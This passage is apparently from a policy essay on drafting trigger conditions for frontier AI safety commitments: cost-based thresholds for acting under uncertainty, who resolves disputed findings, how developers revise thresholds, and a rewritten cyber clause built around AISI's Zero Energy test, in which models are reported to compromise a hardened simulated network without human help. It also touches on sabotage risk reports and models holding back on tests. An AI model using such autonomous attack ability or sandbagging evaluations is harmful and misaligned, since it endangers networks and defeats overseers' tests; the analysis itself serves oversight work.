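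Suppose that adding filters and delaying a release costs $50 million if these precautions are unnecessary, and that omitting them when they are needed costs $950 million. The developer should then act if *p*, the probability that they are needed, is above 50 / (50 + 950), or 5%, which is the upper-end rule for a 90% interval. The central rule is right only if the two mistakes cost the same, and the lower-end rule is right only if acting unnecessarily costs 19 times as much as failing to act when needed.

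At a probability of 40%, as in the estimate of 1.9, acting is worthwhile if a miss is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. In the biology trial, the pooled estimate implies very roughly a 13% chance that the models of 2025 at least doubled a novice's success at a typical task, so a miss would have to be about seven times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting.

The calculation also shows why the same rule should not apply to every precaution. For a halt that costs $18 billion and prevents the same $950 million of harm, *p* has to be about 95%, so evidence that justifies a filter may not justify a halt.

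Nobody can put a reliable figure on M for a catastrophe, but the parties may not need one. If they disagree about whether a miss is ten times or a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the level of proof is somewhere between 0.1% and 9%, and a 40% chance is well above that range. They do need to agree on the level of proof before the estimate arrives. A false alarm mostly hurts the developer, while a miss mostly hurts other people, so a developer that picks the level afterwards will be tempted to pick a high one.

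### Precautions without proof

A precautionary default treats the condition as met unless someone can rule it out. Anthropic applied one in May 2025, when it activated the safeguards required by ASL-3, the third of its AI Safety Levels. These included filters on users' questions and the model's answers about chemical and biological weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky explains that the company could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

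The company carried the default over to later models. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Opus 5 as able to help with weapons that are not novel. Anthropic seems to give doubt less weight at the higher threshold, for novel weapons. It judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Fable 5.1 fell short of that threshold, and released it with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Such a difference may be reasonable, since stronger precautions are more burdensome. A drafter who wants it should write it into the two thresholds, so that readers don't have to infer it from reports on individual models.

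OpenAI's classification of GPT-5.3-Codex shows how a default can work with tests. The company set what it called canary thresholds on three hacking tests and described high scores on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. A model that failed any of them was probably below High, as OpenAI had concluded about GPT-5.2-Codex, which did not perform consistently enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, but this was weak evidence that it had reached High, because the simulated networks had no defenders and were tidier than real ones. OpenAI treated it as High anyway, which led to the dispute over its safeguards.

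OpenAI also uses a default in scoring. Models sometimes refuse to answer questions in its biology tests, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as correct answers. This rule is easy to write into a commitment, and it keeps a dangerous model from getting a low score because it refused to answer.

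Anthropic's older threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher was harder to apply. A forum post by wunan quotes the researcher Hjalmar Wijk on the evidence about Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's tests of AI research were all close to saturation, and the staff who used the model most reported a median speedup of twofold in their work and a mean above threefold. Wijk suspected that these reports were inflated but saw very little evidence that ruled out an imminent acceleration. Anthropic determined that the next model, Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult".

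Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to set out the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic chose to write reports on the risk of sabotage for Opus 4.6 and every later frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. These reports cover much of the same ground, so the company did much of what the commitment would have required without conceding that the threshold had been crossed. This was a sensible way to make the disputed finding matter less, but it did not strengthen the evidence for it. In May, METR reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and thought the section did not adequately support its conclusion. A staff survey in the report was little help, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Under a strict precautionary default, the admitted difficulty of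 ruling out the threshold would probably have been enough to treat it as crossed.

### Buffers and early warnings

A drafter can also leave room for error by setting the threshold below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in effective compute. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, the tests must trigger the commitment at 10. If the developer tests at every fourfold increase, a model still under the threshold at 9 units is next tested at 36, which triggers the commitment well before the model reaches 60.

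The arithmetic works, but nobody could check that the tests had such a buffer, because a test measures what a model can do now and the buffer depends on what a model with six times the effective compute would do. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not make such predictions with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions, and it dropped the fixed figure from the new policy. The company thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving smoothly. By the same reasoning, a sudden jump would have been a serious problem.

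A buffer in the test's own units is easier to apply. In the invented hacking commitment, the alarm could sound at two programs out of twenty instead of three. If repeating the test usually changes a score by no more than one program, a model that breaks into only one is unlikely to be capable of breaking into three. This buffer covers measurement error, but it gives no extra time if one model breaks into a single program and its successor, six weeks later, breaks into eight.

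A model is supposed to cross an early-warning level before it becomes dangerous, so crossing it is not evidence of a catastrophe. METR could therefore rate the risk from Anthropic's July models as low while thinking that they had plausibly crossed such a level. Crossing one should trigger preparation, such as building the next safeguards or starting a long trial before anyone urgently needs its result.

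A drafter who uses both a buffer and the upper-end rule risks counting the same doubt twice. In the estimate of 1.9, the upper end of the interval is about 1.6 times the central figure. If an interval is proportionally as wide, its upper end reaches a line at 2 once the central estimate is about 1.27. If the drafter also lowers the line to 1.5 as a buffer, a central estimate of 0.95 is enough, and the company would have to act even though its best guess is that AI has not sped up progress at all.

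### A trigger that fires for every model

That example is an extreme form of the common objection that a company can almost never rule anything out. The problem is growing as models improve faster than the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI already routinely treats its recent models as High in biology. If every new model meets a condition, people can no longer use it to identify which models deserve more attention.

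The precaution still protects people despite this loss of information, and a developer can routinely run a filter on questions about pathogens on every model. A default with no exit is a more serious fault, which a drafter can fix by specifying what evidence would end the precaution. For instance, the developer could drop it if a laboratory trial put the upper end of the interval below a doubling. With tasks as hard as the core ones in the biology trial, a trial would need about 460 people in each group to have an 80% chance of showing this, even if the model gave no help at all. If 30% of novices could finish the task unaided, about 76 in each group would be enough, so whether the exit is usable depends on the choice of task. Gupta and colleagues describe a different exit, in which Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse, repeated the study's tests and found that the model no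 longer exceeded the thresholds.

A default can also give a company a strong reason to weaken the safeguards, since they will apply to every model whatever the evidence shows. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic revised its policy so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. The company called the change minor, and Karnofsky thinks that guarding against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available, but the change did narrow the precaution. In the same post, Karnofsky describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. A precautionary default relieves the pressure to say that models lack the abilities, but not the pressure to say that the safeguards will be strong enough. The commitment therefore has to define the safeguard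 as exactly as the trigger, as the invented one does with its two hundred hours of attempted attacks.

ASL-3 has a better record than this objection suggests. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become as resistant to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very much like the policy. He is unsure whether that was worth all the effort, but a purely symbolic precaution would not have required so much work.

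Anthropic stressed the objection that "we cannot rule it out" persuades few outsiders. It wrote that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case" when it wanted other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky adds that if one company slowed down on such evidence, most people would see it as crying wolf. I think the objection is right about persuading others, but it counts against a default only if the same finding must both trigger a developer's own safeguards and persuade outsiders. A developer can put filters on its own model without convincing anyone, while asking a government to restrain a whole industry takes stronger evidence.

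A commitment can therefore provide for two findings, "not ruled out" and "shown", with a separate consequence for each. Gupta and colleagues make a similar distinction between preliminary screening signals and confirmed findings of risk. For the invented hacking commitment, the clause might read:

> If the institute cannot establish how many programs the model broke into, it reports the lowest and highest numbers the evidence allows. If the highest number is three or more, the developer withholds the model as though the condition had been met. If the lowest number is three or more, the institute also notifies the government. The developer may request a new test at any time, and the result of the new test replaces the earlier range.

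In the earlier example of the destroyed logs, the range would be two to four programs. The developer would withhold the model but could ask for another test the same day, and the institute would not notify the government. The developer would also have a good reason to keep backups.

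## Who decides, and who may change the wording

The institute in the invented hacking commitment is an unusually good resolver. Its staff run the test themselves, they gain nothing from either result, they report within thirty days, and the developer has agreed to accept their findings. Real resolvers rarely have all these advantages, because the people who know most about a model usually work for the company that built it.

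### Company officers

Anthropic's current policy assigns "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application" to its Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. A risk report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies.

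The same officer proposes changes to the policy and receives reports of violations. Staff can instead report a violation to another executive, or to a board member if the report concerns the officer. About once a year Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, such as issuing reports on time, but the review does not cover whether its conclusions were right.

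OpenAI's leadership makes the decision with advice from an internal group, and the board can reverse it. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind left approval of its response plans to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. Outsiders have no vote under any of these arrangements.

Officers can see every log and rule within hours, so they are good resolvers for a condition that leaves nothing to interpret. They are poor resolvers when the condition includes a word like "significantly", because they would choose its meaning already knowing the test results and what the company would lose if they ruled that the condition was met.

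### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work. One person told Reuters that the information a lab most wants to protect can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

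Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions.

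METR had worked under stricter terms before. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions. METR's later November assessment was heavily redacted despite its more generous terms, probably because its team had seen far more sensitive material, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues had read only the company's internal report. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

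On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group takes no payment, OpenAI must approve the staff it sends, and OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. The full report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about redactions.

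Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project that placed six people at OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

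Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, which these terms do not provide. Many safety researchers told NPR much the same (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Under these terms, Transluce could find that a model OpenAI uses only internally meets a trigger condition, but be unable to tell the public. Apollo's rule on employee interviews gives OpenAI some control over the evidence for a finding against itself. A commitment could let the resolver assume that missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case, as courts sometimes do when a party withholds documents.

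### Reviewing a finding and making one

So far these evaluators review findings, or the evidence behind them, but do not make the findings that trigger a precaution. Under Anthropic's policy, for example, the threshold for automated research is met only if Anthropic determines that it is. METR said in November that a crossing was plausible, but even if METR had been certain, the condition would not have been met without Anthropic's determination.

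A commitment could easily say "METR determines" instead of "we determine", but METR would also need a question it could answer. A reviewer can usefully comment that something is "plausible", but a resolver has to answer yes, no or "not ruled out". *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher, warns against talk of "verifying" and "auditing" when companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could verify. An outside resolver given a vague condition would substitute its own judgment for the company's. That is an improvement if the resolver is more impartial, but its ruling would be no easier to predict.

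METR's impartiality is also disputed. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not impartial enough. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many of METR's people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

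For formal external reviews, Anthropic's policy excludes anyone who has a financial interest in the company or a relative, partner or housemate who works there. This rules out the worst conflicts of interest, but not those arising from friendships or a shared office. Gyges's point about revocable authority is harder to answer. A commitment could give the resolver a fixed term and bar the developer from replacing it while a finding is pending, but a developer that can rewrite the commitment can also remove that protection.

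### Government bodies

A developer cannot dismiss a regulator. In the European Union, the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, and its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, the threshold for systemic risk. If the Commission designates a model as a systemic risk on other evidence, the developer must wait at least six months before asking it to reconsider. The Office can demand documents and test a model itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can fine the developer or order it to restrict or withdraw the model, and the EU's courts can review those decisions.

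The Office can therefore determine whether a model poses systemic risk under the Act, but not whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. Under the code of practice that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, companies define their own risk tiers and the Office monitors whether they follow the code.

Anthropic concedes in its policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Such a law could give a finding legal force, but it would still need conditions that an official could apply.

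### How the credit market decides what counts as a default

A credit default swap is a contract that pays the buyer if a borrower, such as a company or government, fails to meet its debts. Thousands of these contracts can depend on the same borrower. Since 2009, committees set up by ISDA, the derivatives trade body, have decided for the whole market whether a default or similar "credit event" has occurred.

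At the time of the Greek debt crisis, each regional committee had up to fifteen voting members, ten from banks that deal in swaps and five from investment firms. A ruling needed 80% of the votes, or twelve out of fifteen. If the vote fell short, the question went to three outside experts. Two of them could overturn the committee's leading answer if 60% or fewer of the members had backed it. If more had, overturning it took all three.

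In early 2012 Greece asked private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. The contracts insuring the bonds paid out on a restructuring only if it bound every bondholder, and Greece called the exchange voluntary. On 1 March the committee for Europe ruled unanimously that no credit event had occurred yet. Many commentators were outraged, because investors were about to lose most of their money and the insurance seemed worthless.

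In February, however, Greece had passed a law that let a large majority of bondholders impose the exchange on the rest. Greece used the law on 9 March, and the committee ruled the same day, again unanimously, that a credit event had occurred. An auction later valued the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers of the swaps paid the other 78.5%, about $2.5 billion in total.

Both rulings depended on one observable fact, whether Greece had forced the unwilling bondholders to take part. The committee could rule quickly because the wording left it little to judge. Its members were not independent, since the banks could hold swaps whose value depended on the ruling. The rules relied instead on mixed interests among the members, a high majority and outside review. Each member also had one vote, whereas voters on a disputed Polymarket question get more votes if they hold more tokens.

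An AI developer could not easily copy this committee, because its members would be rival developers who would have to see one another's secrets, whereas Greece's decision was public. Rivals might also vote "yes" to hold back a competitor, or "no" to avoid a precedent that could later apply to them. The design would work better for appeals, where a small panel reads a finished report and only has to decide whether the resolver applied the condition correctly.

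### Microsoft, OpenAI and the arrival of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI made billions of dollars depend on a much vaguer event. Their agreement excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from the technology that Microsoft could use, and it let OpenAI's board decide when the company had achieved AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Both "most" and "outperform" are open to dispute, and OpenAI stood to gain from declaring that it had achieved AGI, because that would deny the technology to its largest partner.

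The Information reported in 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Wired later reported that this was a separate test for "sufficient AGI", and that Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met it. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, although a projection of future profit is not. Profit is also a poor proxy for intelligence, because a company can earn a lot from a modest system or lose money on an extraordinary one.

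In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but the panel's confirmation of AGI would end OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments and could end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. The announcement did not name the panel's members or specify the definition of AGI they would apply.

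OpenAI and Microsoft revised the deal again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, subject to a cap, so the panel no longer makes its most valuable decision. Both companies had excellent lawyers, and after trying a board, a profit figure and a panel, they chose a date for the payments. Drafters of safety commitments can sometimes use a date too. If a security project will take two years and the developer will almost certainly need it, a promise to start in January works better than a promise to start when a threshold is met.

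### Comparing the resolvers

| Resolver | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | All the company's evidence | Low | Hours or days | Final unless the board steps in |
| Embedded evaluators | Much of it, within agreed limits | Moderate, since the company chooses them | Weeks or months | None, because they only comment |
| EU AI Office | Whatever it can obtain by law | High | Probably months | Binding, subject to the courts |
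| ISDA committee | Mostly public facts | Low for each member, higher as a group | Days | Binding on the contracts it covers |
| AGI panel | Not announced | Described as independent | Not announced | Could end payments and some access, until the 2026 revision |

No single resolver does well on every criterion, so a commitment can divide the work among several. The developer supplies the logs, an outside evaluator makes the first finding by a fixed date, and a panel of three hears appeals. The precautions should start with the first finding and continue during the appeal. Otherwise a developer could appeal every finding and release the model before the panel ruled.

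### Revising a threshold as models approach it

An independent resolver is of little use if the developer can change the condition the week before the ruling. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the scaling officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes strengthened it. The 29 April version, for example, let the Trust demand an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. But three of the four revisions after February changed a capability threshold.

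Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the company's models as of 15 July, one week after the latest wording of the threshold for automated research took effect and seven weeks after the wording for novel weapons did. The report discloses both changes near the front, but it covers every model then available to the public, including some that Anthropic had trained and released under earlier wording.

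The best argument for revision is that the early wording was often wrong. Under the April text, for instance, Anthropic might have announced runaway progress when nothing had sped up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky objects to treating every change that makes a policy less binding as dishonourable, and thinks people should judge each change on its merits. He writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected revisions to be so hard. Other companies would presumably also promise little if they could never correct a mistake.

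However, the company that changes the threshold is the one it restrains. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he takes these documents seriously but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically falls short, he expects the company to act as though it had crossed. He wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a crossing "should not count", because they will be good at finding reasons to dismiss it when a release is due.

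Mowshowitz would let companies loosen their commitments. Like Karnofsky, he recognises that a rule nobody can relax has to be lenient from the start. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening, especially when a company makes the change in response to a pending event, and he wants companies to accept some harm from keeping a rule that now looks foolish. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about what to release.

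Anthropic's later conduct counts somewhat against the cynical view. In July it made the threshold for automated research harder to meet, and in November it announced that it had met the new threshold anyway. But by then it had dropped its general commitment to pause, so the finding had much milder consequences for the company than it would have had a year earlier.

### Rules for changing a condition

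One possible rule is to judge each model by the text in force when its training began. Suppose the developer in the hacking commitment raises the threshold from three programs to six on 1 May. One of its models has been in training since March, and it starts training another in July and a third in December. Each eventually breaks into four programs.

| Rule | Training began in March | Training began in July | Training began in December |
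|---|---|---|---|
| Text in force at the test | Not met | Not met | Not met |
| Text in force when training began | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Both texts count until six months after publication | Met | Met | Not met |

If the text in force at the test applies, the developer can change the threshold to suit a model it has already trained. The training-date rule prevents this, but the developer can still change the threshold the day before training starts, when smaller experiments may have given it a good idea of what the next model will do. The rule in the last row mostly prevents this too, by applying the old text to any model whose training begins within six months of the change.

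People also disagree about whether a change loosens a commitment, as they did over Anthropic's new wording on novel weapons. Nobody has to settle this if the old and new texts both apply during the transition and meeting either one's trigger condition is enough to trigger the commitment. A stricter text then takes effect at once, and a looser one waits until the transition ends.

"When training began" also needs a definition, because developers often build new models on old ones. It should mean the date of the first training run that contributed to the model's weights. Otherwise, a developer could call a few weeks of later training a new start. A condition about the pace of progress does not concern any one model, so it has to use the date of the finding instead.

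A six-month transition would also leave several wordings in force at once. If it had applied to Anthropic's threshold for automated research, the versions from May 2025, February 2026, April 2026 and July 2026 would all have been in force on 15 July. The February wording, which is ambiguous about productivity, would have stayed in force until October. Companies could avoid this overlap by collecting their changes and publishing them once or twice a year. An outside resolver could shorten the wait for changes that correct a real error.

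Karnofsky had been pushing for the February rewrite for about a year. If Anthropic had published a draft halfway through, the six-month notice period could have run while staff finished the text. This would help answer an objection Karnofsky might raise, that six months is too long to live with a bad rule. He considered the rewrite urgent and thought the old policy was distorting the company's work every day.

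Publishing the finding under both texts costs less than delay and is useful even without it. In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, one of the original text and one that anticipated the company's corrections, with an appendix on the differences. A developer could do this for the first few models after a threshold changes. With Claude Opus 4.8, a separate finding under the old wording on novel weapons would have shown whether Anthropic's critics were right that the change mattered. It would not have settled which finding triggers the precautions, so the commitment has to do that itself:

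> The developer publishes every change to this commitment, including a change of resolver. Only the new text applies to models whose training begins at least six months after publication. Any other model meets the condition if it meets the old or the new text, and the institute reports its finding under both. The institute may shorten the six months to correct an error, but not while it is testing a model that the correction would affect.

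A developer bound by this clause will sometimes sincerely believe that a finding is mistaken. It can then let the finding stand and announce that it is waiving the precaution, with its reasons. METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies included a similar exception for developers whose competitors were racing ahead. They could continue, but had to tell their staff, their board and the government that they were using the exception and that their scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky now worries that using such an exception would teach other companies that they can drop a commitment once it becomes inconvenient. Rewriting the threshold teaches them the same thing and also leaves no record that a model crossed the old one.

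## Common failures and a trigger rewritten to avoid them

Ten drafting faults account for most of the disputes described so far.

| Fault | A case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Two readings | The autonomy phrase in OpenAI's clause on GPT-5.3-Codex | Put every condition in the same sentence as the duty |
| Undefined words of degree | "Material" in the Akorn merger | Give a number or a borderline example |
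| Unclear joining of conditions | The Maine dairy's missing comma | Number the items and write "any" or "all" |
| No stated baseline | Anthropic's doubled pace of AI progress | Name the period and the data to compare with |
| Unspecified test conditions | Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3 | Fix the setup, tools, attempts and scoring |
| A source that ends | LIBOR | Name a replacement and a formula for the switch |
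| A proxy that misses the harm | Pandemic bonds during the Ebola outbreak | Add a general backstop |
| No rule for uncertainty | The laboratory trial with 153 novices | Say what happens if nobody can tell |
| An interested resolver | OpenAI's board and the arrival of AGI | Have an outsider make the finding |
| A line moved late | Anthropic's research threshold, reworded a week before an assessment date | Keep the old text for models already in training |

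A careful editor can catch double meanings, vague words of degree, unclearly joined conditions and missing baselines by reading the text. The remaining faults are harder to repair because each requires a decision, such as whether the trigger counts as met when the evidence is inconclusive, and drafters sometimes leave that decision open because they cannot agree.

### The Critical threshold as it stands

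OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity has several of these faults. In April 2025, when the text was new, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the threshold "sounds extremely high". OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the threshold, but it had not done so by September, when it rated Astra as Critical.

A model can reach the threshold in either of two ways. Doubtful words are in italics. In the first, a *tool-augmented* model *can*, without "*human intervention*", produce zero-day exploits for "*many hardened* real-world *critical* systems". The exploits have to be "*functional*" and "of *all severity levels*". In the second, the model can plan and carry out an attack on *hardened* targets from nothing more than a "*high level*" goal, and its strategy has to be both "*novel*" and "*end-to-end*".

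| Doubtful word | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| can | In one attempt out of how many? |
| tool-augmented | With whose tools, and why only on the first route? |
| functional | Does the attack have to work every time, or once? |
| all severity levels | Flaws of every level, or of any level? |
| many | Three systems, or thirty? |
| hardened | By what standard, and with or without a team responding to alarms? |
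| critical | Does a web browser count, or only something like a power station? |
| human intervention | Does restarting a crashed server count? |
| end-to-end | Does the attack start outside the network, or may it start inside? |
| novel | A new technique, or a new combination of old ones? |
| high level | How much can the instructions give away? |

It is clear that either route is enough, because OpenAI joined the two with "OR" in capitals and confirmed this reading in September. OpenAI also uses figures elsewhere in the same table. Its Critical threshold for AI self-improvement covers a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months.

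To support its rating of Astra, OpenAI described expert-led tests in which the model produced working attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. Two systems may not count as "many", and OpenAI did not say which route it was relying on. Its plain-language summary also changed the rule about human intervention to "without a person guiding each step", which seems to allow occasional help.

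The consequence is also loosely worded. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, so on a literal reading it could resume as soon as it had written them down. Elsewhere, the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, a test that does not appear in the threshold's text. It then paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security controls. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and evaluation met those controls, while its largest planned training run was still on hold. This was a sensible response to an uncertain result, but nobody could have predicted it from the framework.

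### The result from Zero Energy

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder test of the threshold in December. Its Zero Energy test simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network and, unlike with its earlier networks, did not deliberately plant a way in.

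The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168, and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven that finished, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. An unrelated equipment fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

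AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits from the technical report. The network had automated protection but no security team responding to attacks, its software lacked the latest updates, and one standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They still had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks they effectively started with a foothold.

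AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating. The results are relevant only to the second route, because one simulated network is not "many" real-world systems.

The present wording settles how some of these facts count. Success in every completed run satisfies any reading of "can". The missing safeguards don't invalidate the result either, because OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best tools available, to approximate what an attacker could get out of it.

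It is much less clear whether a network without active defenders counts as "hardened". OpenAI's lower threshold, High, covers automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", so a target for Critical presumably has to be tougher, but OpenAI doesn't say by how much. AISI followed many standard defensive practices when it built Zero Energy, and security experts reviewed the design, but nobody was there to respond to an alarm. In April, AISI had described its earlier networks as easier than real ones partly because they lacked active defenders.

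The wording also leaves unclear how the setup error affects the result. An "end-to-end" attack would normally include getting into the network, and a critic could say that the models skipped part of that step. AISI plans to include separate starting points outside and inside the network in its next version.

Nobody has had to resolve these points, because OpenAI had already accepted the Critical rating for both models. A developer that wanted to avoid a halt would have had two reasonable arguments for rejecting that rating.

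### A replacement clause

The clause below keeps OpenAI's two routes but turns each into a test. It assumes that AISI would agree to act as resolver.

> 1. A model meets this condition if AISI finds that it has passed the network test or the software test, or makes a finding under paragraph 8. "Model" includes any group of models that the developer runs or sells as one system.
> 2. In the network test, the model gets thirty runs on Zero Energy, built as AISI designed it. The model starts outside the network with no login credentials. Automated defences are on, but nobody responds to alarms. The model passes if it achieves AISI's objective in at least one run.
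> 3. In the software test, the model gets thirty runs on each of ten widely used programs, which AISI lists in advance and keeps fully updated. The model passes if, for at least three of the ten programs, it uses a flaw unknown to the program's maker to take control of the computer running the program.
> 4. In both tests, AISI uses the version of the model that refuses least and the best tools it can obtain. The tools may include other AI models, except those that already meet this condition. AISI gives the model the objective and no advice. Staff may restart failed equipment. A run ends after 300 million tokens or seven days, whichever comes first.
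> 5. AISI finds "met", "not met" or "not ruled out". It finds "not ruled out" if a fault in the test, missing records, signs that the model held back, or continuing progress when a run ended prevents it from saying whether the model would pass under paragraphs 2 to 4. The developer may then request a new test.
> 6. The developer gives AISI the latest version of the model every two months during training, and the final version at least thirty days before release. AISI publishes its finding within thirty days of receiving each version. If AISI is late, the finding is "not ruled out" until it publishes. AISI may test a released model again when better tools appear.
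> 7. If the finding is "met" or "not ruled out", the developer does not release the model, or use it outside isolated computers, until safeguards at the Critical standard are in place. If the finding is "met", the developer also stops training the model until then.
> 8. AISI may also find the condition met on any other evidence that the model could cause severe harm, as this framework defines it, by attacking computer systems without human direction. A failed test is not evidence against such a finding.
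> 9. If AISI stops running Zero Energy, or announces that it no longer measures the ability to attack hardened networks, AISI runs Irregular's FrontierCyber suite instead. The passing score is the midpoint between the highest score of a model that failed the network test and the lowest score of a model that passed it. A model that met the condition before the switch still meets it.
> 10. If the developer changes this text, any model whose training began before the change, or begins within six months after it, meets the condition if it meets either version.

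The clause drops the word "novel" because two experts can always argue about whether an attack is new. Instead, the network test has no planted route, which serves most of the same purpose, and the software test requires a flaw that the maker did not know about. The clause also replaces "severity" with a statement of what the attack has to achieve.

AISI's twelve runs were enough to test models that always succeed, but too few to test a weaker model. A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all twelve runs 28% of the time. If there were thirty runs, it would fail all of them only about 4% of the time.

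The extra runs are cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or about $2.30 per million. At that price, the 330 runs in the two tests would cost about $230,000 even if every run used its full token allowance.

The most debatable choice in the clause is counting a single success in thirty attempts as enough. The case for it is that a criminal can make thirty attempts for a few thousand dollars. But thirty attempts on a real company would probably set off alarms, while a clumsy failure in the simulation has no consequences. A developer might reasonably ask for three successes instead.

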